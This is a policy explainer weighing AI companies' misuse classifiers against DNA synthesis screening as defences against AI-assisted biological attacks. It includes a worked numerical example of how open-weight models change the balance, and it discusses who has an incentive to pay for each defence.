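The argument for concentrating on a strong classifier and fast repairs is that a developer can test the classifier, improve it within weeks and run it on every conversation at little cost. Anthropic argues that its classifiers would reduce risk even if an attacker needed only brief help, and that many known jailbreaks make the model's answers worse.

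Anthropic also thinks that robust defences against biological weapons are hard to build and that an attack might come without warning. But it is cautious about extending its safeguards to every use that might help with novel weapons, because this could slow valuable research and the company isn't sure the benefit to society would justify that.

A company's classifier protects only that company's models, which is the case for spending more on other defences. The Frontier Model Forum warns that as training becomes cheaper, other developers may build equally capable models without safeguards. It considers defences outside AI especially important in that situation. The Forum's members use classifiers themselves, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this limitation.

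A simple example shows how much depends on open-weight models. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon. Some can get equally good help from an open-weight model, and the others have to get past a classifier. The table shows how many would succeed with the current classifier, a better one, or the current one plus DNA screening that stops half of the people who get help.

| People with an equally good open-weight model | Classifier stops 95% | Classifier stops 99% | 95% classifier plus DNA screening |
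|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 26.3 |

If nobody has a good open-weight alternative, improving the classifier prevents more attacks than adding screening. Once about three of the 100 people have one, screening prevents more. The example assumes that the two improvements cost the same and that screening works equally well against both groups. Screening that caught only a tenth of attackers would be a much weaker option, and screening would not help against cyberattacks.

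The two approaches also differ in who has a reason to pay. A developer that improves its classifier makes its own product safer, and it doesn't need anyone's permission. DNA screening protects people from misuse of every company's models, so each developer may prefer to let others pay for it. A DNA supplier that screens carefully may also lose customers to one that doesn't. AI companies can share what they know about misuse and help build better screening software, but only a law can make every supplier use it.
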